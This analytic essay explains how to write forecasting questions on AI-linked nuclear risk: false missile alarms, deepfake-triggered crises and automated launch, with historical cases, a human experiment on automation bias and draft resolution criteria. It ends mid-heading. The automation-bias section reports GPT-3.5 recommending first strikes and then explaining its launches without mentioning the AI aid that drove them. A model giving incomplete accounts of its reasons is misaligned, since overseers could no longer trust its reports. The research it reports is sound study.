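An alarm can also reach the rungs out of order. On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD began putting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Defense Secretary's secret account for Carter, says that in less than two minutes bomber crews got the order to start their engines. More than ten minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, he called it to end the incident, when all the command posts already thought the data were wrong. The alarm therefore reached the fourth rung, the engine order, before the second, the conference.

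Forces can go on alert with no sensor involved. In August 1984 President Reagan joked into a live microphone that he was about to bomb Russia. Two days later, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, a low-level Soviet officer put troops in the Far East on alert for about half an hour.

The "leader informed" rung is the hardest to check. The National Security Archive, a research institute, has posted online a White House table from February 1977 that lists who joined each kind of call. A communications duty officer joined threat assessment conferences, but the President did not. He could join only at the next stage, the missile attack conference, and Barrett and colleagues knew of no such conference in American history.

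Staff close to the President have heard of false alarms. In his 1996 memoir, former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other sensors showed nothing. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) dates this to November 9, 1979, while *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. After the November alarm, sources told the *New York Times* that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. A question about whether that alarm reached the White House would have resolved No within the year, but a judge today couldn't be sure of the answer.

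Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command quoted by Barrett and colleagues, explains that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, meaning what analysts already believed about the enemy's plans. Any two of the three justified high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence already pointed towards an attack, so a warning from either satellites or radar could be enough. Officers would also have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. In *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), Wallace, Crissey and Sennott used NORAD's data on false alarms and assumed a policy of launching on warning. They estimated about a 50% chance that a lengthy crisis would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. That risk is much higher than the counts from calm years suggest, so a forecaster who uses those counts for a period that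 may include a crisis will probably put the probability too low.

### Testing a draft on past alarms

Writers can test criteria on events whose outcome they already know. Here is a plausible first draft:

*Resolves Yes if credible reports show, within one year, that a nuclear-armed state's warning system falsely indicated a missile attack, and that senior officers formally assessed the threat or commanders put nuclear forces on alert.*

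Because AI had no known part in any of the six cases below, the draft leaves it out and tests only severity and disclosure. The year starts on the day of the event.

| Event | Do the full facts fit the draft? | When the public learned | Result after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data at NORAD, November 9, 1979 | Yes | Two days later | Yes |
| Faulty chip at NORAD, June 3, 1980 | Yes | Within about four months | Yes |
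| Soviet satellite alarm, September 26, 1983 | Arguably | In the 1990s | No |
| Norwegian research rocket, January 25, 1995 | Yes, if a real rocket can cause a false alarm | Within days | Yes |
| Hawaii alert, January 13, 2018 | No | At once | No, on a sensible reading |
| Indian missile into Pakistan, March 9, 2022 | No | The next day | No |

In the 1979 case, test software that simulated a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display. Ten fighters took off, as did the President's emergency command plane, without him on board. Newspapers had reported the incident by November 11, so the draft question resolves correctly, but they wrongly blamed a staff member for loading a training tape. The National Security Archive calls that explanation a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the precise failure.

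The June 1980 alarms became public even though the Defense Secretary had told Carter that the fixes should proceed "with a minimum of publicity". Hart and Goldwater's unclassified report appeared in October.

The draft fails most clearly on the 1983 alarm. Petrov had about five minutes to judge the satellite warning, and the outside world heard about it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Even a judge with all the facts might hesitate. Barrett and colleagues treat the alarm as roughly equivalent to an American threat assessment conference, but Petrov reported a malfunction, not an attack, so a strict reader could say that no formal assessment took place. American names for the rungs don't fit other countries' procedures very well.

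In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian rocket carrying scientific instruments for a possible submarine-launched missile. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The operators had detected a real rocket and were wrong only about its purpose, so a forecaster who thinks a false alarm means that nothing was there would expect a question about false alarms to resolve No. The same problem arises with an alarm in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. Odom (1980) explains in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. His memo of March 15 says that the conference began at 9:32 p.m. on March 14,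 while Hart and Goldwater list it under March 15. Both dates can be right, because it was already March 15 in Greenwich, but a question that closed at midnight would have needed to name a time zone.

The Hawaii alert came from an employee of the state's emergency agency, not a sensor. During a drill, the employee sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the islands, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. The draft question should resolve No, but its wording is accidentally ambiguous. The phrase "a nuclear-armed state's warning system" could be read to include Hawaii's system, because Hawaii is a state in a nuclear-armed country.

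India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile that came down in Pakistan, whose military announced it the next day. This was not a false alarm, but it belongs in the test because a headline about "nuclear incidents" would lead many forecasters to count it. India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, then dismissed three air force officers five months later for departing from procedure, so a judge who settled the cause in the first week would have blamed the equipment.

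In a seventh case, on October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon called Odom at four in the morning, and he told Brzezinski that it was "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Hart and Goldwater dated their report October 9, 1980. If their report was the first to publish the alarm, it came six days too late for the draft to count the case.

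These dates allow a rough estimate of the disclosure probability, the chance that an event becomes publicly known before the question closes. At least seven threat assessment conferences took place between January 1978 and June 1980. Three of them (November 1979, March 1980 and June 3, 1980) were public within a year, which gives about 43%. The true figure is probably lower, because the count leaves out any conferences that remain secret, and the March alarm might have stayed secret too if the June alarms had not prompted an investigation. If conferences happen at random about twice a year and each has a 43% chance of disclosure, the chance of at least one in a given year is 86%, but the chance that the public hears about at least one is 58%. A forecaster who ignores disclosure will therefore give too high a probability, even with a perfect understanding of warning systems.

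There is too little public evidence to say whether the old rate still holds. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony from September 1985, reported that NORAD had addressed the faults but that false events continued.

### The officer who confirms the warning

Hart and Goldwater were reassured that trained people judged the data at every step and that only people could order a response. In June 1980 those people did well, noticing that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, that the missile counts followed no sensible pattern, and that different command posts had different numbers. They did worse in November 1979. According to the National Security Archive, within eight minutes of screens showing 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way.

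If an AI system had put those missiles on the screens, its error and the officers' acceptance of the warning would both have been but-for causes of the alarm. The officers would have had nothing to accept without the error, and the alarm would have stopped at the first stage if they had rejected it. A question that excludes "human error" to isolate AI would exclude almost every serious false alarm, because when humans must confirm an alarm, it can hardly become serious unless someone believes it or at least passes it on.

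Officers may also be more willing to believe a machine that has been right before. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports an experiment with 113 people on automation bias, the excessive reliance on automated advice. Each participant read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had 25 early-warning indicators and a minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

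One group of participants saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had manipulated it. This AI aid was reliable in all four practice crises for one of these two groups and made one glaring mistake for the other. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly safe, but the aid put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a first strike.

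| Group | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI aid | 8.8% |
| AI aid, reliable in practice | 31.4% |
| AI aid, one bad mistake in practice | 9.1% |

Those percentages represent 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people, so the main result rests on a difference of eight people. About two thirds of the 113 participants reported no relevant expertise, and answering a survey on a screen is very different from working in a warning centre. Tao also had no group that received the same advice from a human, so the effect may come from confident advice in general. Real officers might be more careful because the stakes are higher, or more trusting after years of accurate output.

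A judge could still use figures like these to apply a causal test to a human decision. If the aid never made anyone less likely to launch, about 28% of those who launched with the reliable aid (8.8 divided by 31.4) would have launched without it, and the other 72% launched because of it. A launch by someone using the reliable aid therefore passes the ordinary but-for test, since it probably would not have happened without the AI. It would not meet the stricter wording of the 2022 tournament, which requires the event to have been "extremely unlikely" without AI.

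Tao gave the same task to two older language models, with ten runs per condition. Neither model launched in any run without the aid. With the reliable aid, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation cited the warning data and did not mention the aid. People also give incomplete accounts of their reasons, so a judge who relies on an officer's explanation could easily miss the AI's role.

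### Forecasts by type of detonation

The most important false alarms are the ones that lead to a nuclear detonation. In the spring of 2024, Williams and colleagues asked their experts and superforecasters for the probability of a nuclear detonation, other than a test, before January 1, 2030. They asked separately about deliberate detonations, accidental ones, and inadvertent ones, which follow a false warning.

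| Type | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 0.5% |

A single question about any detonation would have shown that experts were more worried than superforecasters, but not why. The expert median is only twice the superforecaster median for deliberate use, but 13 times as high for inadvertent use and 20 times as high for accidents. So the two groups mostly disagree about how often safeguards and warning systems fail, which is where AI is most likely to make a difference. Asking about each type separately also helps to rank the dangers. The median participant would not have changed their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 after learning of an accidental detonation.

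None of these numbers isolates AI's contribution, though. The forecast for inadvertent detonations combines causes such as an AI system's false warning, a bad chip or sunlight on clouds, and the forecasts for the other two types mix causes too. Williams and colleagues also asked about limiting AI in nuclear command as a policy, but not about AI as a cause of detonations.

A forecaster could multiply the inadvertent figure by the share they expect AI to cause. If that share is a quarter, the expert median gives about 0.3% and the superforecaster median gives 0.025%. These answers differ only because of the older disagreement about false alarms in general. A survey that asked only for the chance of an AI-caused detonation would combine the general risk of false alarms with AI's share of it, and readers might mistake a dispute about nuclear safeguards for one about AI.

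### A finished question

The question below is about false alarms rather than detonations because false alarms happen often enough to give forecasters some history to work from. Each clause is in italics, followed by the reason for it.

*Will an AI system cause a serious false warning of missile attack between 2027 and 2029?*

1. *Resolves Yes if, between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029 (UTC), a national or allied military warning or command system serving China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States wrongly indicated a missile attack, and the conditions below hold.* The list avoids a dispute over which countries are nuclear-armed, since Israel does not confirm that it is. "Military" keeps out Hawaii's emergency agency, "allied" brings in NORAD, and UTC settles cases like the one in March 1980.

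2. *A warning is wrong if no attack was under way, even if the system detected a real object, such as a research rocket, a test missile or a missile launched by accident. A sensor failure counts if officers treated it as a sign of attack.* This settles the argument over the Norwegian rocket. India's missile would count only if a warning system had reported it as an attack. The second sentence covers an AI system that goes silent during a crisis.

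3. *The warning is serious if, in response, officers senior to the duty crew formally assessed whether an attack was under way, commanders raised the readiness of nuclear forces, the head of state or government learned of a possible attack, or anyone with the authority ordered a nuclear launch. It does not matter whether they believed the warning.* Any one of these is enough, because alarms skip rungs. With June 6, 1980, for instance, the judge would not have to choose between GAO and the White House, since the bomber crews started their engines either way. The clause describes what people did and avoids the names of conferences, which differ between countries and can change. The last sentence prevents an argument about what was in an officer's mind.

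4. *An AI system is software that classifies or interprets data using parameters it learned from data. Thresholds that engineers set by hand do not count.* Without this clause the question would be about computer errors in general, and the faulty chip of 1980 might qualify.

5. *The AI system is a cause if the serious response would probably not have happened had the operators still been using the method that the AI system replaced or, if it replaced nothing, had they worked without it. Ignore any other false warning that was enough to produce the same response.* The test applies to the response and not to the sensor reading. If the old software would have made the same mistake but officers would have dismissed it, AI made the difference, as it did for most of those who launched with Tao's reliable aid.

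6. *A person's decision to believe, pass on or act on the AI system's output does not stop the AI system from being a cause, even if the decision was careless.* Otherwise an official inquiry that blamed the duty officer would turn almost any Yes into a No.

7. *The facts must be public by December 31, 2031, through an official document, a named official, or two major news organisations with separate sources. The judge uses the best explanation available on that date.* Two extra years would have caught the radar alarm of October 1979 and given India time to correct its account. They would also catch the imaginary 2028 alert, which a newspaper reported in the spring of 2030. They would not have caught the Soviet alarm of 1983, and a window long enough for that would leave forecasters waiting more than a decade for their scores.

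8. *If the public learns of a serious false warning but the evidence does not show that an AI system probably caused it, the question resolves No.* Annulling the question instead would throw out some of the years in which a serious alarm did occur. The cost is that the forecast becomes the chance that an AI-caused alarm happens and that somebody can show it. The writer should therefore publish a second question with the AI clauses removed, so that readers can tell a No that followed a known alarm from a No in years when no alarm came to light.

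## Writing questions about crises triggered by deepfakes

Deepfakes can be video, audio or still images, and they usually start on social media or in private messages. Outsiders can often examine them within hours, whereas the military holds most of the evidence about a false alarm in its own warning system. It is harder to find out whether a leader believed a deepfake, and whether the leader would have done the same thing without it.

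A deepfake triggers a nuclear crisis only if six things are true, and different people hold the evidence for each.

| Link | Evidence that could settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The fake exists | The file, plus proof that the event or statement never occurred | Fact-checkers, news archives, the person shown |
| Someone made it with AI | Forensic analysis, or the forger's admission | Forensic specialists, AI companies, the forger |
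| A decision-maker saw it or heard about it | Message logs, briefing papers, a public reply | The leader's office, sometimes the public |
| The decision-maker believed it | Notes of meetings, remarks at the time | The leader and a few aides |
| The decision-maker acted on it | Orders, and any reasons recorded with them | The government |
| The act was nuclear in character | Alert orders, movements of weapons, public threats | The military and rival intelligence agencies, or everyone if it was a threat |

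Fact-checkers can often settle the first two links from the file alone. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Labeled 'Iran Attacks A Nuclear Site On The Israeli Side...'* (2026) examined a clip shared in late September 2026. A detection tool rated it 98.4% likely to be AI-generated, and the clip had been circulating since at least March 8. Detection tools make mistakes, so a judge should want a second analysis. The earliest known post shows only that the fake is at least that old, so a question that requires the fake to have been made after the opening date could be impossible to settle.

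A deepfake's popularity is weak evidence about the third link. ThePrint lists an AI-generated video of an Iranian strike on Dubai that got more than 200 million views on Facebook, but a view count doesn't show whether a defence minister watched it. Private messages leave better records. In June 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes the department's warning to its embassies, which says that the impersonator contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two people.

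The cable is excellent evidence for the first three links, but it doesn't show whether the recipients believed the messages. Goldman (2025) found no public evidence that any of them did, though a foreign minister who fell for a fake voicemail would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Experiments might at least show how often trained people are fooled. Biometric Update describes one with NATO in which Reality Defender, which sells detection software, showed deepfakes to experienced military planners during a simulated war. The company profits if planners do badly, so someone without a product to sell should repeat the experiment before forecasters rely on it.

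### How the probability shrinks

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that a deepfake leads to a nuclear alert or threat in the next three years. The numbers below are invented, though their rough scale has some basis. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* found more than 110 AI-generated fakes about the 2026 Iran war in its first two weeks, so 200 fakes on nuclear subjects in three years is a reasonable guess.

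| Link | Share that pass | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes about nuclear threats or attacks | | 200 |
| Made with AI | 80% | 160 |
| Seen by a decision-maker in a nuclear-armed state | 5% | 8 |
| Believed | 20% | 1.6 |
| Acted on | 25% | 0.4 |
| The act is nuclear in character | 10% | 0.04 |

An expected 0.04 events means about a 4% chance of at least one. If half of those leaders would have done the same thing anyway, a but-for test cuts the chance to about 2%. If the public learns about only half of the remaining cases in time, the chance that the question resolves Yes is about 1%.

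Two forecasters who agree on every number in the table could still give very different answers if they define "crisis" differently. One who counts any official action would expect 0.4 events, which implies a 33% chance of at least one, while one who counts only nuclear acts would say 4%.

Multiplying the links also gives the wrong answer if the forecaster uses an average for each one. Suppose half of the eight fakes reach a leader in calm times, when 10% of them are believed, 10% of those lead to action and 2% of the actions are nuclear. The other half arrive during a confrontation, when the figures are 30%, 40% and 18%. The averages match the table's 20%, 25% and 10%, but working through the two halves separately gives 0.087 expected events, more than double the table's figure. Almost all of the risk comes from confrontations, because every link is stronger then. Forecasters should therefore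 estimate the chance of a confrontation first, then multiply the links using probabilities that apply during one.

### The White House deepfake market

Few people have written questions of this kind. One is Manifold's *Will a deepfake impersonating a White House official lead to a military...*, which was about an incident involving US troops by October 7, 2025, and resolved No on October 18.

The market worded its causal test in three ways, with "lead to" in the headline, "directly leads to" in the main criterion, and "directly contributed to" in a list of conditions further down. A deepfake that made an existing quarrel slightly worse may have contributed to a clash without leading to it. "Directly" doesn't help much, because people use the word for both short and long causal chains. On Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, a trader complained that nothing would ever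 resolve Yes under the words "directly and unambiguously", while the OECD's incident monitor described a fake video of Ukraine's president as a case of AI "directly leading to misinformation".

The definition of a military incident was also loose. Besides hostilities, it included "significant operational responses", which might mean a squadron taking off or a base locking its gates for an afternoon. The criteria did not require anyone to believe the deepfake.

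The requirement that a deepfake exist ruled out almost nothing. The criteria set no start date and counted the Secretary of State as a White House official, so the Rubio voicemails from June arguably met the requirement. The question then depended on whether an incident occurred and whether a deepfake caused it.

People could easily have disputed how this market should resolve. Suppose that on October 1 a fake video shows the Defense Secretary announcing strikes on an Iraqi militia, and that evening the militia fires rockets at an American base, as it had twice in September. The Pentagon says the video had nothing to do with the attack, but a newspaper quotes a militia commander who says it did. American troops were certainly involved in hostilities. The market accepted confirmation from any one of the Defense Department, intelligence agencies or reputable news organisations, so the newspaper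 report could be enough despite the Pentagon's denial. Under the wording "contributed to", the answer is probably Yes. Under "directly leads to", the answer is unclear, and on Manifold the person who wrote the question usually decides.

On September 13, with 24 days left, the Manifold price was 11%, with 27 traders. At that rate, the chance over a year would be about 83%, which surely nobody believed. The small stakes explain the price better than any view about deepfakes does. One trader bought a single mana of Yes and pointed out that a No would make no difference to them. The most successful trader made 164 mana, on a site that gives new users 1,000. By the end there were 40 traders, and about four fifths of the trading volume had come after September 13. Hardly anyone had a reason to correct the 11% price, so it is a poor estimate of the risk from deepfakes.

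### Six episodes of false media

No public case has all six links in the chain. Checking past episodes against it shows where the chain broke in each one and which question wordings would have counted the episode.

| Episode | Made with AI? | Did a decision-maker see it? | Believed? | Acted on? | Nuclear act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Israeli threat to Pakistan, 2016 | No | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Yes, a threat |
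| Zelensky surrender video, 2022 | Yes | Yes, Zelensky himself | No | He denied it | No |
| Rubio voicemails, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No public evidence | None known | No |
| Video of Pakistan's army spokesman, 2025 | Yes | Not known | By some news outlets | By some news outlets | No |
| *Daily Telegraph* front page, 2025 | Probably | Yes | Apparently | Yes, in a speech | No |
| Iranian commander's quotation, 2026 | Only the picture | Yes, at least the words | Unclear | Yes, in a speech | No |

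The closest case came in 2016, when a website called AWD News published a story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) reports that the story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had already left the job. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter on December 23 that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry said the next day that the story was false, according to The Daily Star's *Duped by fake news, Pakistan minister makes nuke threat to Israel*.

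Asif's tweet easily passes a but-for test, because without the story he would have had no threat to answer. The evidence that he believed the story is thinner. The *New York Times* account, carried by NDTV, said that he "apparently" did, which seems to be an inference from the tweet. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear risks, uses the case to show that decision-makers can fall for false information. No deepfake was involved, though, so a question about AI would have resolved No.

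In March 2022, hackers put a deepfake on a Ukrainian newspaper's website in which President Zelensky seemed to tell his troops to surrender. The Independent's *Facebook removes 'deepfake' video of Ukrainian president* reports that a hacked television channel broadcast the video, while Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) says that the message ran as text along the bottom of the screen. Fortune (2022) quotes the researcher John Scott-Railton, who said that the fake "wasn't convincing, and he could reply fast". But OECD's *Deepfake Video of Zelensky Surrender Sparks Misinformation During Ukraine War* (2022) records it as an AI incident that caused panic. A question that used the OECD's threshold would have resolved Yes on this video, even though it did not trigger a crisis.

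In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for several days after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. The fighting could have led to a nuclear incident, and a lot of false material circulated. One video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Chatterjee (2025), in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, found that the voice was AI-generated and did not match his lips. According to Alt News, several news outlets published reports based on the video and later deleted them. A question that relied on "major media reports" and closed before the deletions could have counted the fake admission as real.

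Days after the fighting stopped, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that the *Daily Telegraph* had called Pakistan's air force the "undisputed king of the skies", which the newspaper never did. Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* said the article appeared to be AI-generated, while Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* said only that it may have been. A senior minister of a nuclear-armed state therefore repeated a fake in parliament, but praising an air force isn't a nuclear act, and AI's role is uncertain.

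The 2026 episode reached more powerful people. On August 5, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, an Indian account on X claimed that Ahmad Vahidi, the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had vowed to keep pursuing nuclear weapons. *From India to Israel to US*, by Stephen N R, traces the quotation from that post to Israeli social media, an Israeli television channel and, within hours, a speech by Prime Minister Netanyahu. The American ambassador to the UN reposted it, and Fox News discussed it before telling viewers that it was inaccurate. Ynet searched for any Iranian speech, recording or agency report behind the quotation and found none (*How a fake Iranian nuclear quote reached Netanyahu, Fox News and the...*, 2026).

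According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *印度营销号编造伊朗拥核新闻，美以领导人信了* (2026), the original post included an AI-made picture of Vahidi with a mushroom cloud. But Netanyahu repeated the false quotation, which anyone could have typed without AI. A presence test would count the case because of the picture, although the picture may have made no difference. A but-for test on the AI would probably exclude it. Under either test, the last step in the chain is missing, because Netanyahu's speech was an accusation about Iran's weapons, not a threat to use Israel's.

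### Recycled footage, pretexts and real videos that people call fake

Much false war footage has nothing to do with AI. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) found that a large portion of the misinformation in the May 2025 fighting consisted of old or unrelated pictures, and that video game clips were passed off as evidence of victories. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Gaza strikes and video game clips falsely shared as 'Operation Sindoor'* identified footage from Gaza and from the game Arma 3. But Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*, counted 151 false claims about the Iran war by late August and saw a shift from misused footage towards AI-generated images. People now use the word "deepfake" loosely, so the criteria should require forensic evidence of AI and exclude genuine footage with a false caption. A real video with an AI-made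 voice should count, since the voice alone can make the video false.

Pretexts are harder to handle. After the Vahidi quotation spread, the American senator Rick Scott cited it as proof of "what we've always known" and as a reason why the president had been right to act against Iran. The president had acted months earlier, so the quotation can't have caused his decision. Scott probably believed it, but it probably changed nothing. Conversely, a leader who wants to put missiles on alert might need an excuse that his cabinet will accept, and use a video he knows is fake to get his way. Nobody at the top would have believed the deepfake, but the alert would not have happened without it.

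A question writer has to decide whether the question is about leaders being deceived by a deepfake or about any effect the deepfake has, including its use as a pretext. Deception is the better choice here because it is what most people fear from deepfakes, and a leader determined to act can usually find another excuse. The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether the leader believed the fake. A workable rule is to presume that officials believed it if they cite it as a reason for their actions, unless there is evidence that they knew it was fake.

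The same rule applies to fakes made by governments. A question should count a case where one government fools another with a deepfake, but not one where a government makes a fake to justify its own alert, because its leaders are not deceived. Some official AI media isn't meant to deceive anyone about events. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes a video on Netanyahu's official account that uses an AI-generated voice to show him addressing Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, treats an official account's AI image as disinformation when the aim is to make people think it shows a real incident. A forecasting question should depend less on the maker's aim than on whether the person who gave the order was deceived.

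The existence of deepfakes can also do damage by leading people to dismiss real photos and videos as fake. In March 2026, social media users decided that a genuine video of Netanyahu was AI-generated because he seemed to have six fingers. PolitiFact confirmed that he had five. According to Dawn, he then posted new footage in which he asked whether people wanted to count his fingers. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found that people had labelled authentic photographs from the 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran as fakes. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot and Alimardani, 2026) argues that generative AI lets every side in a war cast doubt on documented events.

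In a nuclear crisis, dismissing a genuine message as fake could be worse than believing a convincing fake. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, an immediate call from Delhi might have been the best way to calm things down. If Delhi calls after a similar accident in 2028, Pakistan's generals may remember the Rubio voicemails and not believe the caller, even if they recognize the voice. The six-link chain doesn't cover this case because its first link is missing, so the case needs a separate question about whether an official dismissed a genuine message as AI-generated and raised an alert as a result.

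### Question text

*Will a deepfake trigger a nuclear alert or nuclear threat between 2027 and 2029?*

1. *Resolves Yes if, between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029 (UTC), China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States took a nuclear step because of a deepfake, as defined below.* The dates apply to the step and not to the deepfake, so nobody has to establish when the forger made it. An old fake can resurface, as the video of the Israeli nuclear site did.

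2. *A nuclear step means that commanders raised the readiness of nuclear forces or moved nuclear weapons outside their routine, that anyone with the authority ordered a nuclear launch, or that the head of state or government, the defence or foreign minister or the top military commander publicly threatened another country with nuclear weapons. Reminding a country of those weapons as a warning counts as a threat.* Without the last sentence, traders would argue about whether Asif's tweet was a threat or a statement of fact. Forecasters who care only about alerts should have a separate question, since threats are much more common and much easier to see.

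3. *A deepfake is audio, an image or video that someone made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real event or statement that did not occur. Old footage with a false caption, video-game footage and invented text do not count, even if an AI-made illustration accompanies them.* This excludes the Vahidi post, where the falsehood was in the words. It includes genuine video with a forged voice.

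4. *At least one person who ordered, recommended or announced the step had seen the deepfake or heard about its contents, and took them to be real. The judge presumes this if that person cited the contents as a reason, unless evidence shows that they knew about the forgery.* This handles pretexts and fakes that a government makes for its own use. "Heard about" matters because leaders often get their information from aides. The clause leaves out a government that recognises a fake but raises an alert because crowds in the street believe it.

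5. *The step would probably not have happened without the deepfake. It does not matter whether a forgery made without AI would have had the same effect.* The first sentence is the but-for test, and removes cases like Senator Scott's, in which the fake only supported an existing view. The second spares the judge from guessing whether the forger would have settled for a fake news story. It also means that the forecast will overstate how much difference AI makes.

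6. *Two independent forensic analyses, or the forger's credible admission, must show that AI was used. A government statement, or two major news organisations with separate sources, must establish the rest. Reports that their publishers have withdrawn do not count.* A detection score from one tool is too little to decide a question about nuclear war. The last sentence comes from the Pakistani spokesman's video.

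7. *The facts must be public by December 31, 2031. If they do not show that every condition holds, the question resolves No.* Ynet and the *New York Times* unpicked the Vahidi quotation in less than two weeks, but it was public from the start. A private voicemail that put missiles on alert could stay secret for decades, so a No will be weak evidence that nothing happened.

8. *A genuine recording that an official dismissed as a deepfake does not count.* Readers will otherwise assume that it does, because the headline brings it to mind.

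The writer should also publish a version that drops the AI requirement and counts any fabricated story, picture or recording. Asif's tweet would have resolved that version Yes. If it is the only such case in the ten years to December 2026, the rate is 0.1 a year, which gives about a 26% chance of another within three years. That is probably too high for a repeat of 2016, because the ten-year count starts with that event, but convincing fake video that is easy to make may raise the true chance.

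## Writing questions about automated launch and AI in nuclear command

In an automated launch, no human decides to fire at the time, whereas in the false alarms and deepfake crises above, a person has to believe the machine's output before anything nuclear happens. There is no public record of an automated launch. A question can ask about three very different things: whether such a launch happened, whether a state has fielded a system that could carry one out, or whether a state has promised not to let machines decide.

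| Question | Known cases | What the public can see | Time needed to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a nuclear weapon launch without a human decision? | None | The launch, but not who or what ordered it | Months or years, if the records survive |
| Has a state fielded a system that could do this? | One possible case, in Russia | Almost nothing, unless insiders talk | Perhaps decades |
| Has a state promised that humans will decide? | Several since 2022 | The full text | Minutes |

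A launch is easy to see, but its cause is hard to determine, and a government may have reasons to lie about it. A government that regrets an attack might blame a computer, because other countries may forgive a malfunction more easily. If a computer did fire the weapons, the government might call the attack deliberate to avoid looking as if it has lost control of them.

Fielded systems are even harder to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a silo looks the same whether or not its software allows a missile to fire without an order. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) says that states would struggle to verify an agreement on AI limits, and recommends that each state impose limits on itself. Accusations by rivals are also poor evidence. At a workshop of 30 specialists described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control,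 and Communications* (2025), participants worried that states would assume the worst case, in which an adversary had connected its warning sensors to automated launch.

### Degrees of human control

Officials often promise "human control", which could describe a president who weighs the evidence for an hour or an officer who has ten seconds to press a stop button. Asking what happens if the person does nothing helps distinguish these cases.

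| Degree | The person's part | If the person does nothing | Automated launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | Chooses whether to launch, perhaps using information from machines | No launch | No |
| Approves | Accepts or rejects a launch that a machine proposes | No launch | No |
| Can veto | Has a chance to stop a launch that a machine has begun | The launch goes ahead | Yes |
| Has delegated in advance | Sets the conditions under which a machine will launch | The launch goes ahead once the machine detects those conditions | Yes |

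A launch that goes ahead because nobody vetoed it is better counted as automated, though some people would disagree because an officer who watches the countdown and lets it run has made a choice. A judge can't tell that officer from one who froze or was out of the room. Counting silence as a decision would also make nearly any machine launch a human decision if somebody had a stop button.

Leaders can also delegate launch authority to other people. If the president is dead and a colonel holds that authority, the colonel still decides, so the launch isn't automated.

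Orders that cover many weapons are less clear. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast, the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi imagines a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike the targets. The president decides to use nuclear weapons, but machines choose the moment and target of each strike. Vaddi says US nuclear delivery systems have no such autonomy now. On the same podcast, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist, thinks a human must make the initial decision but expects commanders would then delegate a great deal, potentially to AI. Question writers therefore need to specify in the criteria whether approval of a whole attack covers each weapon in it, and whether the question is about any launch or only the one that starts a nuclear war.

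### Russia's Perimeter

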